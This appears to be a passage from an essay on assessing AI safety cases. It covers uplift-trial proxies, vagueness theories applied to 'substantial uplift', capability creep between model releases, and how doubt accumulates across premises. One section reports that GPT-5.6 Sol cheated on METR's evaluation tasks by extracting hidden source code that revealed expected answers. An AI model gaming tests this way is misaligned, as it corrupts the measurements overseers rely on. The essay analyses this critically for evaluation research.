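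Both studies used proxy tasks, as the cyber-misuse template does with its capture-the-flag exercises. A proxy task can mislead by being easier than a real attack, as in the laboratory trial, which supplied the equipment and materials, or by being harder, if participants can't get help that a real attacker could find. Gupta and colleagues point out that nobody carried out the plans in their study, so the specialists were only estimating whether each would work.

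Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking a proxy against other safe tasks. Researchers would measure how similar the tasks are, then test whether scores on the proxy predict scores on similar tasks. They suggest requiring, for example, that the proxy explain more than 25% of the variation in those scores before using it to draw conclusions about less similar tasks. That would be better than guesswork, but a proxy could pass with almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The method also wouldn't test whether scores on safe tasks predict performance on the harmful one.

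*Elicitation*, which means drawing out everything a model can do, is a separate problem. Premise 2 of the running example claims that the tests achieved this. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants who had access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment.

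Trials could understate the danger, because a determined attacker would learn to use the model better. Righetti takes this possibility seriously but says that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone as well as people with and without it. This would at least show how much of the model's ability the users were leaving unused.

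Better proxies and better-trained participants would reduce these doubts, because they are doubts about facts.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

Better data help less when the result depends on which scoring rules the evaluators choose. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. To do this, evaluators give a model software tasks of various lengths and estimate the length at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time it would take a person, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

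GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, and doing so gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). When it counted those attempts as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

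Changing the scoring from failure to success multiplied the estimate by more than 20, whereas the top of the interval under METR's usual rule is 8 times the bottom. The choice of scoring rule therefore mattered more than the sampling error shown by the interval. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

More tasks would narrow each interval but would not show which rule to use for attempts in which the model cheated. The right rule depends on what the evaluators want to know. Finding the hidden answer is no evidence that a model can complete a long engineering project, but it may be evidence that the model can break into computer systems. Discarding the attempts is not neutral either, since it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

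METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A safety case that quoted only "11.3 hours" would leave out the scoring rule and the other evidence METR relied on.

### What measurement leaves over

Suppose researchers could remove all of these problems. They run a trial of the real task with a million skilled users of the model in each group, everyone agrees on the scoring, and the success rate rises from 5% to 9%. The trial has measured what premises 1 to 3 were meant to establish, so the reviewer no longer needs them but still needs a reason to accept premise 4.

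That reason has to come from outside the trial, and someone can reject it while accepting every measurement. The reason might be a risk estimate of the kind Koessler and colleagues recommend, or a comparison with the help people already accept from search engines and textbooks.

A practical evaluator might reply that the developer can define "substantial" as a factor of 2, write that down before the trial and keep to it, without having to discover what the word really means. Many laws work this way. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is useful even though nobody believes driving becomes dangerous at 71.

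Fixing the cut-off in advance also makes it harder to excuse an unwelcome result. Gupta and colleagues recommend setting criteria before collecting data partly for this reason, and Righetti urges companies to think ahead about which trial results would lead them to deploy safeguards. If researchers have to change a criterion later, they can still do so before they know which group the change will favour. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success on one task to a fifth of its original level after the trial ended, but before they learned which participants had used models.

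This reply is sufficient for many purposes. People can use a stipulated cut-off to trigger further tests, compare studies or hold a company to a promise. Its exact position hardly matters when the result is far from it. If a precise trial found a ratio of 1.05, for example, the result would be well below the cut-off whether it was set at 1.5 or 3.

A cut-off needs more justification in a safety case, where it supports a claim that deployment is safe. If the developer in the running example stipulates a factor of 10 instead of 2, premise 4 becomes true by definition, and premise 3 becomes easier to believe, since a weak model is very unlikely to raise novices' success tenfold. But premise 5 now means that the risk is acceptable even if success rises from 5 in 100 to 49 in 100, and the assessor has no reason to keep 0.95 confidence in it. The stipulation has moved the doubt from one premise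 to another. A developer can choose any cut-off in advance, but must then show that uplift below it would keep harm within the regulator's limit.

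## Is a borderline claim true, false or neither?

If nobody sets a cut-off, premise 4 depends on the ordinary meaning of "substantial", and a rise from 5 to 9 successes in 100 is a borderline case. Philosophers disagree about whether a borderline claim is true, false, neither, or true to some degree. A reviewer needs some answer, because the answer affects which premises an argument may use and how far to trust its conclusion.

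### The sorites paradox

Theories of vagueness try to solve the *sorites paradox*, an ancient puzzle that takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, presents it with a series of 4,000 men. The first is 7 feet tall and each of the others is a hundredth of an inch shorter than the man before him, so the last is under 4 feet. The long form of the paradox has thousands of premises:

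- Man 1 is tall.
- If man 1 is tall, then man 2 is tall.
- If man 2 is tall, then man 3 is tall.
- And so on, down to man 4,000.

Each conditional seems undeniable, because a hundredth of an inch is too little to matter. The argument needs only one rule of inference, *modus ponens*, which derives "B" from "if A then B" and "A". After applying it 3,999 times, a reasoner must conclude that a man under 4 feet is tall.

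The short form has the same conclusion but replaces all the conditionals with one general premise: if a man is tall, then anyone a hundredth of an inch shorter is also tall.

Now take 10,000 novices attempting the task in the running example. With the internet alone, 500 succeed. A model that raises this to 5,000 plainly gives substantial uplift, and one success fewer surely can't make substantial uplift insubstantial. But after 4,400 such steps, a rise from 500 to 600 is substantial too. The argument works just as well upwards. Starting from 600, which is not substantial, and adding one success at a time, a developer could "prove" that 5,000 is not substantial either. (A series of slightly stronger models would raise the same problem in practice.)

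The obvious response is to reject the general premise. In ordinary logic, this means accepting that some exact number of successes is substantial while one fewer is not, which is also hard to believe.

To compare the main responses, suppose people could draw the line for "substantial" anywhere from a factor of 1.5 to 3 without misusing the word. In a group of 10,000, that is 750 to 1,500 successes. These possible boundaries are the *admissible cut-offs*. Their range is invented, like the rest of the example. Premise 4 treats every rise below a factor of 2, or 1,000 successes, as insubstantial.

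### A sharp boundary that nobody can find

*Epistemicists* hold that vague words have sharp boundaries, hard as that is to believe, and that nobody can know where these are. Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, says in *Précis of "Vagueness"* that a borderline claim is true or false, and we cannot know which. On this view, the general premise of the sorites is false because one step in the series crosses the boundary. Premise 4 is true if the boundary for "substantial" is at 1,000 successes or above, and false if it is lower.

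People who have all the relevant information may still hesitate or disagree over a borderline case. According to Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, epistemicists take this as a sign of ignorance, while other philosophers take it as a sign that there is nothing to know.

Williamson explains our ignorance of the boundary by saying that knowledge requires a *margin for error*. Suppose the boundary is at exactly 1,000, and a reviewer correctly judges that 1,000 successes are substantial. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary might have been at 1,001, and the reviewer would have made the same judgement and been wrong. The reviewer was right by luck, so the judgement was not knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Williamson compares the boundary to long-term weather because it depends on the habits of so many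 speakers that nobody could work out where it is.

Critics find it incredible that careless everyday usage could fix such an exact boundary. Williamson replies that usage doesn't have to fix it alone, because a claim is false by default if nothing makes it true. Applied to safety policies, this default would make the result depend oddly on wording. If nothing makes it true that a borderline rise is "substantial", the default favours the developer. If the policy asked for "negligible" uplift instead, the same default would count against the developer, because nothing makes it true that the rise is negligible.

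Under epistemicism, vagueness produces "no deviation from classical logic", as Williamson wrote in a reply to a critic, so a reviewer can check the steps of a safety case in the usual way. The reviewer can also assert "This uplift is either substantial or not", but in a borderline case they don't know which half is true and shouldn't assert either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ferry owner who concedes that the ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", and so concedes that he doesn't know it is seaworthy. In the same way, a developer who admits that premise 4 is borderline can't then assert it.

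An epistemicist could still give premise 4 a probability. Each number of successes in the borderline zone has a small chance of being the boundary, and rounding them all down to zero would contradict the belief that a boundary exists. The philosopher Hartry Field finds this attitude unintelligible, since no rational man fears that he has just crossed the threshold of old age. Epistemicists answer that somebody who bet against every possible threshold would lose one of the bets. Even if they are right, a probability for premise 4 would differ in practice from the 0.87 for premise 3, because no study could find the boundary of "substantial".

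### True on every admissible cut-off

*Supervaluationists* deny that there is a hidden boundary. Fine (1975) proposed in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. The claim that a rise to 5,000 successes is substantial is true, because it holds on every admissible cut-off. The same claim about 900 successes is neither true nor false. Premise 4 is also neither, because it is true on cut-offs from 2 to 3 and false on those from 1.5 up to 2.

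For supervaluationists, the general premise of the sorites is false, because every cut-off separates some pair of neighbours in the series. But each cut-off separates a different pair, so no particular conditional is false. Supervaluationists therefore assert that one success makes the difference, but won't say of any given success that it does. Some critics suspect that they don't sincerely mean the first claim.

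Fine defends this kind of statement by comparing vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John went to a river bank but not to a financial one. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on either meaning of "bank", but neither half is true on both meanings. Likewise, "this uplift is substantial or it isn't" can be true even though neither half is.

His main argument is that borderline claims can have logical relations with each other, which he calls *penumbral connections*. If a blob's colour is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both borderline, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the line puts the blob on both sides. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is borderline. Supervaluationism distinguishes these two conjunctions, as a theory has to.

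The running example has a connection of this kind, because "substantial" appears in both premise 4 and premise 5, and a higher cut-off makes premise 4 more plausible and premise 5 less plausible. A developer can make each premise look good separately by assuming a high cut-off in premise 4 and a low one in premise 5. The argument would then be an equivocation, and a reviewer who assessed the premises one at a time could miss it.

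Under supervaluationism, classical inference stays valid unless the argument contains words like "definitely", in which case some familiar patterns fail. If it is true that an uplift is substantial, then it is substantial on every cut-off, so it is definitely substantial. Classical logic would then let us infer that an uplift that is not definitely substantial is not substantial. Supervaluationists reject that step, since the uplift may be borderline. Similarly, a developer who shows only that evaluators found "no definite evidence of substantial uplift" has not shown that the uplift is not substantial, because the evidence may be inconclusive and the uplift may be borderline.

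On this theory a reviewer may assert whatever is true on every admissible cut-off, which excludes premise 4.

Fine has since moved away from supervaluationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 2020 he had come to think that no single case is borderline in itself and that indeterminacy belongs to a whole range of cases. He still thinks nobody can deny that a particular man is either bald or not. But he now denies the conjunction of these claims for every man in a sorites series, because it would imply a sharp cut-off. His view requires a logic weaker than classical logic, and Williamson objects that this logic rules out too many harmless inferences.

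### Truth by degrees

Degree theorists give each claim a value from 0 (clearly false) to 1 (clearly true). Suppose that the value of "this rise is substantial" climbs evenly from 0 at 750 successes to 1 at 1,500. For a rise to 900, the claim then has a value of 0.2. Moving down by one success reduces the value by 1/750, so each conditional in the borderline zone has a value of about 0.999. This offers an attractive explanation of the long sorites, in which every conditional seems true because it is nearly true, but the small shortfalls add up.

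The theory also needs rules for combining values. In the most common version, which *True, Truer, Truest* sets out, "A and B" takes the lower of the two values, "A or B" takes the higher, and "not A" takes 1 minus the value of A. These rules give wrong values when two claims share a vague term. In Keefe's example, Tim and Tek are both borderline tall, and Tim is slightly taller. "Tek is tall and Tim is not" should have a value of 0, because nobody can count the shorter man as tall but not the taller one. But each half has a value near 0.5, so the rules give the whole sentence a value near 0.5 too.

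The same thing happens with uplift. Suppose model A raises successes from 500 to 1,100 and model B raises them from 500 to 1,200. The last column of the table uses the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's alternative rules.

| Claim | Lowest-value rule | Edgington's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A gives substantial uplift | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| B gives substantial uplift | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B does and A does not | 0.53 | 0.13 |
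| A does and B does not | 0.40 | 0 |

The claim in the last row is absurd, since B helps novices more than A does. Yet the lowest-value rule takes the smaller of 0.47 and 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, which makes the claim almost half true. Adjusting the numbers would not help, because the rule uses only the values of the two halves and, as Fine argued, two borderline claims can have the same values whether or not they exclude each other. The rule gives even "Donald is bald and not bald" a value of 0.5 if Donald is a perfect borderline case.

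The rule for "or", which takes the higher of the two values, has a related fault. Someone who can't decide whether a man is tall or of average height can often say confidently that he is one or the other. When both values are middling, the rule doesn't account for that confidence.

Edgington calls her values *verities*, meaning degrees of closeness to clear truth, and they follow the rules of probability. The verity of "P and Q" is the verity of P multiplied by the verity Q would have if people decided to count P as definitely true. If model A's uplift counts as substantial, model B's must too, so the claim that B's uplift is not substantial gets 0, and the last row is 0.47 × 0 = 0. The 0.13 in the third row is the share of cut-offs that fall between the two models.

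Premise 4 has a value of about 0.67 under both sets of rules. Its weakest instance is the claim that a rise just below 1,000 successes is not substantial, and if that is true, no smaller rise is substantial either. But the 0.67 depends on spacing the cut-offs evenly from 1.5 to 3. Spacing them by equal percentage steps would give 0.58, and the meaning of "substantial" gives no reason to prefer either method.

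Whether classical inference rules remain valid depends on how degree theorists define "valid". One popular definition requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise. Under the lowest-value rules, modus ponens fails this test. Keefe gives a case in which "A" has a value of 0.5 and "if A then B" has 0.7, but "B" has only 0.2. A second definition requires only that wholly true premises lead to a wholly true conclusion. Modus ponens is valid under this definition, but the definition guarantees nothing about the conclusion when a premise has a value of 0.67. Edgington complains that such definitions leave people "inferentially impotent in the presence of vagueness".

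Nicholas Smith's definition of validity requires the conclusion to be at least 0.5 true whenever all the premises are more than 0.5 true. The running argument could pass this test, but a reviewer would learn only that its conclusion is at least half true, which is a poor basis for releasing a model.

Edgington's account does better here because classically valid arguments remain valid, and the conclusion's verity can't fall short of 1 by more than the sum of the premises' shortfalls. Ernest Adams proved the counterpart of this result for uncertain premises. If the other four premises of the running example were clearly true, the conclusion would have a verity of at least 0.67. In the long sorites, by contrast, about 750 shortfalls of 1/750 add up to 1, so the conclusion can be clearly false. A reviewer may therefore reason from premises that are nearly true, provided there aren't too many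 of them.

### Keefe's objections to verities

Keefe's first objection concerns the short form, whose general premise is false on every cut-off and so has verity 0. Yet people find that premise about as compelling as any of the individual conditionals. Edgington can't explain this by saying that the premise is nearly true, as she did for the conditionals in the long form.

Edgington answers that the long form is more basic, because people have to understand a general statement through its instances. Keefe replies that this gets the order of belief wrong. Nobody has considered whether man 237's height settles the status of man 238. People accept the conditional linking the two men because they already think a hundredth of an inch is too little to matter, which is a reason to accept the general premise itself.

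Switching back to the lowest-value rule wouldn't solve degree theory's problem. The general premise would get a value of about 0.999, which explains why the premise is appealing. But an argument with one clearly true premise and one nearly true premise would then have a clearly false conclusion, so a reviewer could no longer trust even short arguments.

Keefe is a supervaluationist, so she also has to say that the general premise is false although it seems true. She explains that it seems true because it has no false instance and because people may confuse it with a similar statement about what is definitely so. Degree theorists can give the same explanation, but she argues that the degrees then contribute nothing to it. Her objection removes one of the main reasons for adopting Edgington's theory but doesn't refute it, and she acknowledges that it doesn't refute degree theories in general.

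Her second objection matters more for safety cases. People can usually tell how confident they are by introspection. An author who believes each sentence in her book may still doubt that the whole book is free of error, without having to calculate that doubt from her confidence in each sentence. Verities are harder to detect. For a simple claim such as "man 2,000 is tall", a person's inclination to agree may be a fair guide to its verity. For general or compound claims it can be badly wrong, as in the short sorites. People also can't always calculate the verity of a compound claim from its parts, because they often accept the compound claim first and use it to learn about the parts.

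A reviewer who finds Premise 4, a general claim, "90% convincing" is reporting how confident they feel, which may have little to do with the premise's verity. The figure of 0.67 came from an invented range of cut-offs and an arbitrary spacing between them, neither of which a real reviewer would have.

Decock and Douven (2017) argue that verities could come from the way concepts relate in a conceptual space, which would give verities the structure of probabilities. Their account could justify the rules in the table, but a reviewer would still need a way to find the verity of a particular premise. What verities measure is also disputed. Edgington thinks that her framework and ordinary truth and falsity describe the same phenomenon without competing, but *Verities and truth-values* argues that they do compete.

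### Treating premise 4 as a rule

Keefe suggests a simpler guide to reasoning with vague premises. People should use a premise if it is true on every admissible cut-off and reject it if it is false on all of them. If it is true on some and false on others, they have to decide from the context whether to stipulate that it is true. This stipulation excludes some of the cut-offs, and the other premises must then be true on every cut-off that remains.

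In the running example, stipulating premise 4 excludes cut-offs below 2 but leaves those from 2 to 3. Premise 5 must then hold even with a cut-off of 3, when "no substantial uplift" includes cases where success almost triples. The assessor arrived at 0.95 for premise 5 by assuming a cut-off of 2. To use that figure, the developer has to stipulate that uplift is substantial if and only if success at least doubles, and use this definition in both premises.

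Expressivists think this kind of decision is all there is to settle. They treat vagueness as practical uncertainty about whether to count a borderline case, so a reviewer who shrugs is willing to decide either way and isn't ignorant of any fact. *Vague, So Untrue* (Braun and Sider, 2007) defends the older view that people must remove vagueness before they can apply notions such as truth and implication. On this view, premise 4 isn't yet true or false, and reviewers can't ask whether the safety case is valid until the vagueness is removed.

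A stipulation can still be a bad one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judge a precise replacement for a vague word by its simplicity, its usefulness and how much ordinary usage it preserves. Cut-offs of 2 and 10 are equally simple, but 2 lies inside the borderline zone, so it overturns no clear verdict, whereas 10 would overturn many.

Borderline claims also raise the question of who should decide them. The philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson discusses judges who must rule on a borderline case of drunk driving. A judge is no better than anyone else at telling whether it *is* drunk driving, but somebody who knows what the legislators intended may be better at telling whether the law *should count* it as drunk driving. A regulator that knows why it chose the word "substantial" has a similar advantage over an evaluator who knows only the success rates.

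### Where does the borderline zone begin?

The edge of the borderline zone is itself unclear, which philosophers call *higher-order vagueness*. Twilight is the borderline between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. Similarly, the example assumed that the admissible cut-offs run from exactly 1.5 to exactly 3, but it would be strange if 1.5 were admissible and 1.49 were a misuse of the word.

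Higher-order vagueness brings the paradox back. Bolton (2018), in *Higher-Order Vagueness*, considers someone who solves the original puzzle by saying that some collections of sand are neither heaps nor non-heaps. He asks whether removing one grain could turn a determinate heap into something that is not determinately a heap. If it can't, a new sorites begins. The same argument applies to "definitely substantial", starting from 5,000 successes.

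Supervaluationists face the problem that "admissible" is vague, so it is unclear which claims are true on every admissible cut-off. Fine's early answer was to allow different admissible sets of cut-offs, then different sets of those sets, and so on without end. Degree theorists have a sharp line between claims with a value of 1 and claims just below it, and further sharp lines at every value between 0 and 1. Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A degree theorist could reply that the numbers are only a model, and that a polygon with enough sides is a good model of a circle. Epistemicists can answer most easily, by saying that the borderline zone also has sharp edges that nobody can locate. Williamson counts this among the main advantages of his view.

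Not everyone believes in higher-order vagueness, the idea that borderline cases have borderline cases of their own. Diana Raffman notes that ordinary speakers don't talk about such cases, though defenders answer that people avoid this talk because it is confusing, not because it is meaningless. Bolton concludes, more radically, that no theory of the meaning of vague terms could be strictly correct, although some may still be good theories.

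Two careful reviewers may therefore disagree about whether a case is borderline, so they can't apply the rule "assert nothing about borderline cases" mechanically. A developer can avoid much of the problem by keeping well away from the borderline zone. If premise 4 were that a rise below a factor of 1.2 is not substantial, it would be true on all three theories, whether the zone began at 1.4 or 1.5. To support premise 3, the developer would then have to show that the model raises novices' success from 5 in 100 to less than 6 in 100, which is far more than the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could establish.

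## Can many small increases, each judged harmless, cross a threshold?

Once reviewers have accepted one model as safe, its developer can argue that the next model is safe by showing that it is not materially more capable than the first. This is easier than running new uplift studies.

It is often reasonable to accept a model because it is similar to one already judged safe. If a company fixes a few bugs and the model's scores don't change, another trial with novices would be a waste of money. A talk on FAR.AI's website, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model at once, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. The argument becomes unreliable when each newly accepted model becomes the standard for the next.

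### Who compares new models with old ones?

The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" with regard to a particular risk, according to the final text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The new model must not outscore the reference model on quick benchmarks by more than a negligible margin of error, but the developer may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

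A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by outside evaluators for that risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its developer may not have to publish a summary of the safety report either, so outsiders would be less likely to notice a gradual rise in risk.

The words "minor" and "material" are vague, but the Code limits a developer's ability to justify each new model by comparing it with the last. A reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code's publication. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled its predecessor therefore can't be the reference model for its successor. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts it skipped.

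Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a separate risk analysis when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A model that falls just short of this doesn't need its own analysis. Until Anthropic analyses that model, the next one is still compared with the earlier models, so two small increases in a row count as one larger increase. Every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a risk report on all the models it has released, which raises the baseline for later models. Raising the baseline does no harm if each report assesses the total risk afresh, as Anthropic says it will, but it would do harm if a report mainly argued that little had changed since the last one.

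Stelling and colleagues found that several developers also measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Two companies could take turns releasing slightly more dangerous models, and each could truthfully say that it had added little to what was already available. Anthropic allows such arguments, but if one plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the risk report.

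Developers have a motive to find that a change is small when a larger one would require an expensive reassessment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a similar incentive in Anthropic's earlier policy, which required very costly safeguards, or even a pause, at higher capability thresholds and so gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached them.

### Eight small steps

Suppose that the first model in the running example gives novices no help, so 5 in 100 succeed, and that each new release is allowed to raise the success rate by up to 10% over its predecessor's. The second model could raise it to 5.5 in 100 and the third to 6.05. After eight such increases, the rate would be 10.7 in 100, which is 1.1⁸, or about 2.14, times the original. Each release would have passed the comparison with its predecessor, but the latest model would exceed the factor of 2 in premise 4.

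A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Equal to" is transitive, but "within 10% of" and "not materially different from" are not. Developers can validly repeat the argument from one release to the next only if it relies on a transitive relation.

This problem resembles the sorites paradox, but a precise definition of "substantial" wouldn't solve it. Even if everyone agreed that the threshold was exactly 2, a developer who only compared each release with the one before could pass it without noticing. Vagueness makes the drift harder to stop. If any cut-off from 1.5 to 3 is admissible, the fifth release enters the borderline zone, at a factor of 1.61, and the twelfth leaves it, at 3.14. If a regulator objects to any release in between, the developer can reply that the regulator accepted the previous one, which was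 almost the same.

Smaller increases are also harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 5 successes in 100 to 10 takes about 470 people in each group, but a rise from 5 to 5.5 would take about 34,000. Any trial a developer could afford would therefore probably find "no significant difference" between one release and the next. Comparing the last of the eight releases with the original baseline, however, would take only about 375 people in each group.

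### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical researchers have worried about a similar pattern since at least 2003. In a *non-inferiority trial*, they test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a set margin. They may accept a small loss of efficacy because the new treatment has other advantages. A treatment that passes may become the comparator in the next trial. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, describe how this cycle can gradually make treatments less effective, a problem called *biocreep*. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about testing each generation of coronary stents and heart valves only against earlier ones.

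Regulators try to control the loss through the margin. According to Gladstone and Vach, American and European guidelines call for the narrower of two margins. One preserves part of the comparator's benefit, typically at least half, and the other reflects how large a difference is clinically acceptable. But if each new treatment keeps only half of its predecessor's benefit, the third keeps an eighth of the original benefit. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, therefore recommends basing the margin partly on the comparator's earlier trials against a placebo.

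A comparison also needs a sound starting point. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, says that these trials can be reliable when earlier trials precisely measured a large benefit from the standard treatment and that benefit is relevant to the new setting. The EU Code's exemption for older models does not guarantee a sound starting point, because a model can become a reference without going through the Code's full assessment.

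Poor experiments make it easier to conclude that two things are alike. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial that can't tell an effective treatment from a useless one will tend to find no difference, and so may declare the new treatment non-inferior. The European Medicines Agency suggests including a placebo group where possible, although this can be unethical when an existing treatment saves lives. A similar problem arises when patients don't keep to their assigned treatment. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. In AI testing, two models can look alike because both score near the top of an easy benchmark, or because the evaluators didn't draw out what the newer one can do. Doubt about premise 2 therefore matters even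 more when the safety case rests on a comparison.

Researchers disagree about how common biocreep is. Gladstone and Vach took the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times. When they assumed that 69% of the new treatments were truly less effective than the standard, an average of 52% of the treatments that passed were less effective. When they assumed 50%, the figure was 36%. The simulated trials thus screened out some inferior treatments but let many through. These figures cover a single step and don't measure how losses build up over a chain of trials.

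Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of trials and found that biocreep, where a chain ends in an ineffective or harmful treatment, was rare unless the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next. They did not focus on milder failures, such as a chain that loses half the original benefit.

Their result is only partly reassuring for AI. Some new drugs are better than their predecessors and some are worse, so gains can offset losses. AI developers try to make every model more capable, so changes along the chain tend to go in one direction.

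### Comparing with more than the last version

Medical software is a closer parallel, because companies can change it quickly and often. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated rules for approving updates to software that diagnoses patients. An update could be up to 5 percentage points worse on one measure of accuracy if it was better on another. The table shows the software's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, in three of their simulations.

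| An update must be acceptable compared with | Updates gradually get worse (final sensitivity) | Updates improve, then alternately worsen and improve (final sensitivity) | Every update is much better (average sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| All approved versions, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
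| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

In the first simulation, when each update was compared with the last approved version, the software lost about 7 points of sensitivity, more than the 5-point margin allowed for each comparison. It lost about as much specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Comparing updates with a *fixed baseline*, the first version, prevented almost all of these losses.

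The fixed baseline did badly in the second simulation because, once the software had improved well beyond the first version, later updates could undo much of the improvement and still pass. AI developers could have the same problem with safeguards. If the second model had much stronger safeguards than the first, a rule that compared new models only with the first would let the developer weaken the safeguards in later models.

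A fixed baseline also gets harder to use as it ages. For example, to apply Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons, evaluators would have to either recreate a world with only that year's models or estimate what a team could do in one.

Feng and colleagues' third rule avoids both failures by comparing an update with every version approved so far. It also requires the expected number of bad approvals to stay below 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each new set of tests uses up some of this allowance, which refills as old tests leave the window. The rule slows progress when the updates are good. In the third simulation, the average sensitivity was 75.3% under this rule, compared with 79.0% if the regulator approved everything. The rule also performed poorly when the ranking of the versions kept changing, since an update that looked better one month could be worse the next.

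A developer could also set a *cumulative budget* for change instead of that budget for testing errors. It would limit the total rise in capability since the last full assessment. With a limit of 40% in the running example, three releases that each raise capability by 10% would bring the total rise to 33%, and a fourth would bring it to 46% and require a full assessment. The developer has to measure the total directly, because adding up small estimated differences also adds up their errors.

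### Reassessing on a schedule and during operation

Feng and colleagues doubt that any automatic rule can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts do a comprehensive review every couple of years, with automatic rules in between.

AI developers release models too often for a two-year gap. The EU Code calls for an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, including one for models that are "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk. If a company released a model every month and each raised novices' success by 10%, their success could be 1.77 times as high after six months, or 1.33 times after three. A six-month schedule would therefore also need a cumulative budget or a similar trigger. Full reviews are slow, too. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for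 most evaluations, nearly the whole month between releases in this example.

Developers can also update a safety case while the model is in use. The Code requires them to list the foreseeable conditions under which their argument that a model is safe would no longer hold, and to revise the report if any of those conditions occurs. Other grounds for revision include a serious incident, a near miss, or new tool access that materially changes what the model can do. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change.

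This catches dangers that a comparison between models would miss. Stelling and colleagues point out that attackers may find new methods, or better software around a model may make it more useful to them, even though the model hasn't changed. In the running example, either development could make premise 3 false while premise 1 stayed true. But the approach requires continuous monitoring, and some of the evidence will arrive only after people have misused the model.

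Repeated small changes can also get past this system. A developer might add a dozen tools over a year and judge each addition immaterial. The Code's test is whether changes have undermined the original justification, which suggests measuring them from the date of that justification, but the Code doesn't state this explicitly.

All of these remedies can show a reviewer that success has risen by a factor of 1.8 since the first model, but not whether that rise is "substantial". A cumulative budget, such as the 40% limit, can postpone the question by requiring a full assessment before the total reaches the borderline zone. The assessors will then need premise 4, or something like it, to decide how much further the developer may go.

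## How much confidence survives a chain of uncertain premises?

Suppose the regulator defines "substantial" uplift, in premises 4 and 5 of the running example, as at least a doubling of novices' success. The reviewer can then treat premise 4 as true, which leaves doubts of 0.03, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.05 about premises 1, 2, 3 and 5. None of these looks alarming on its own, but the argument needs all the premises to be true.

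### Adams's theorem

In a valid argument, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion, the doubt in the conclusion can't exceed the sum of the doubts in the premises. This result is usually named after Ernest Adams, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing it first, in 1966.

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) gives a short proof, which is easiest to follow by imagining 100 equally likely ways the world could be.

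1. Take a valid argument with one premise. The conclusion is true in every possibility where the premise is true, so it can't be less probable than the premise.
2. If there are several premises, join them with "and" to make one long premise. Step 1 then applies to the long premise.
3. "A and B" is false only where A is false or B is false. If A is false in 10 possibilities and B in 20, "A and B" is false in at most 30. It is false in fewer if A and B are ever false together, because adding 10 and 20 counts those possibilities twice.
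4. Add the remaining premises one at a time, repeating step 3.

For premises P₁ to Pₙ and a conclusion C, the result is:

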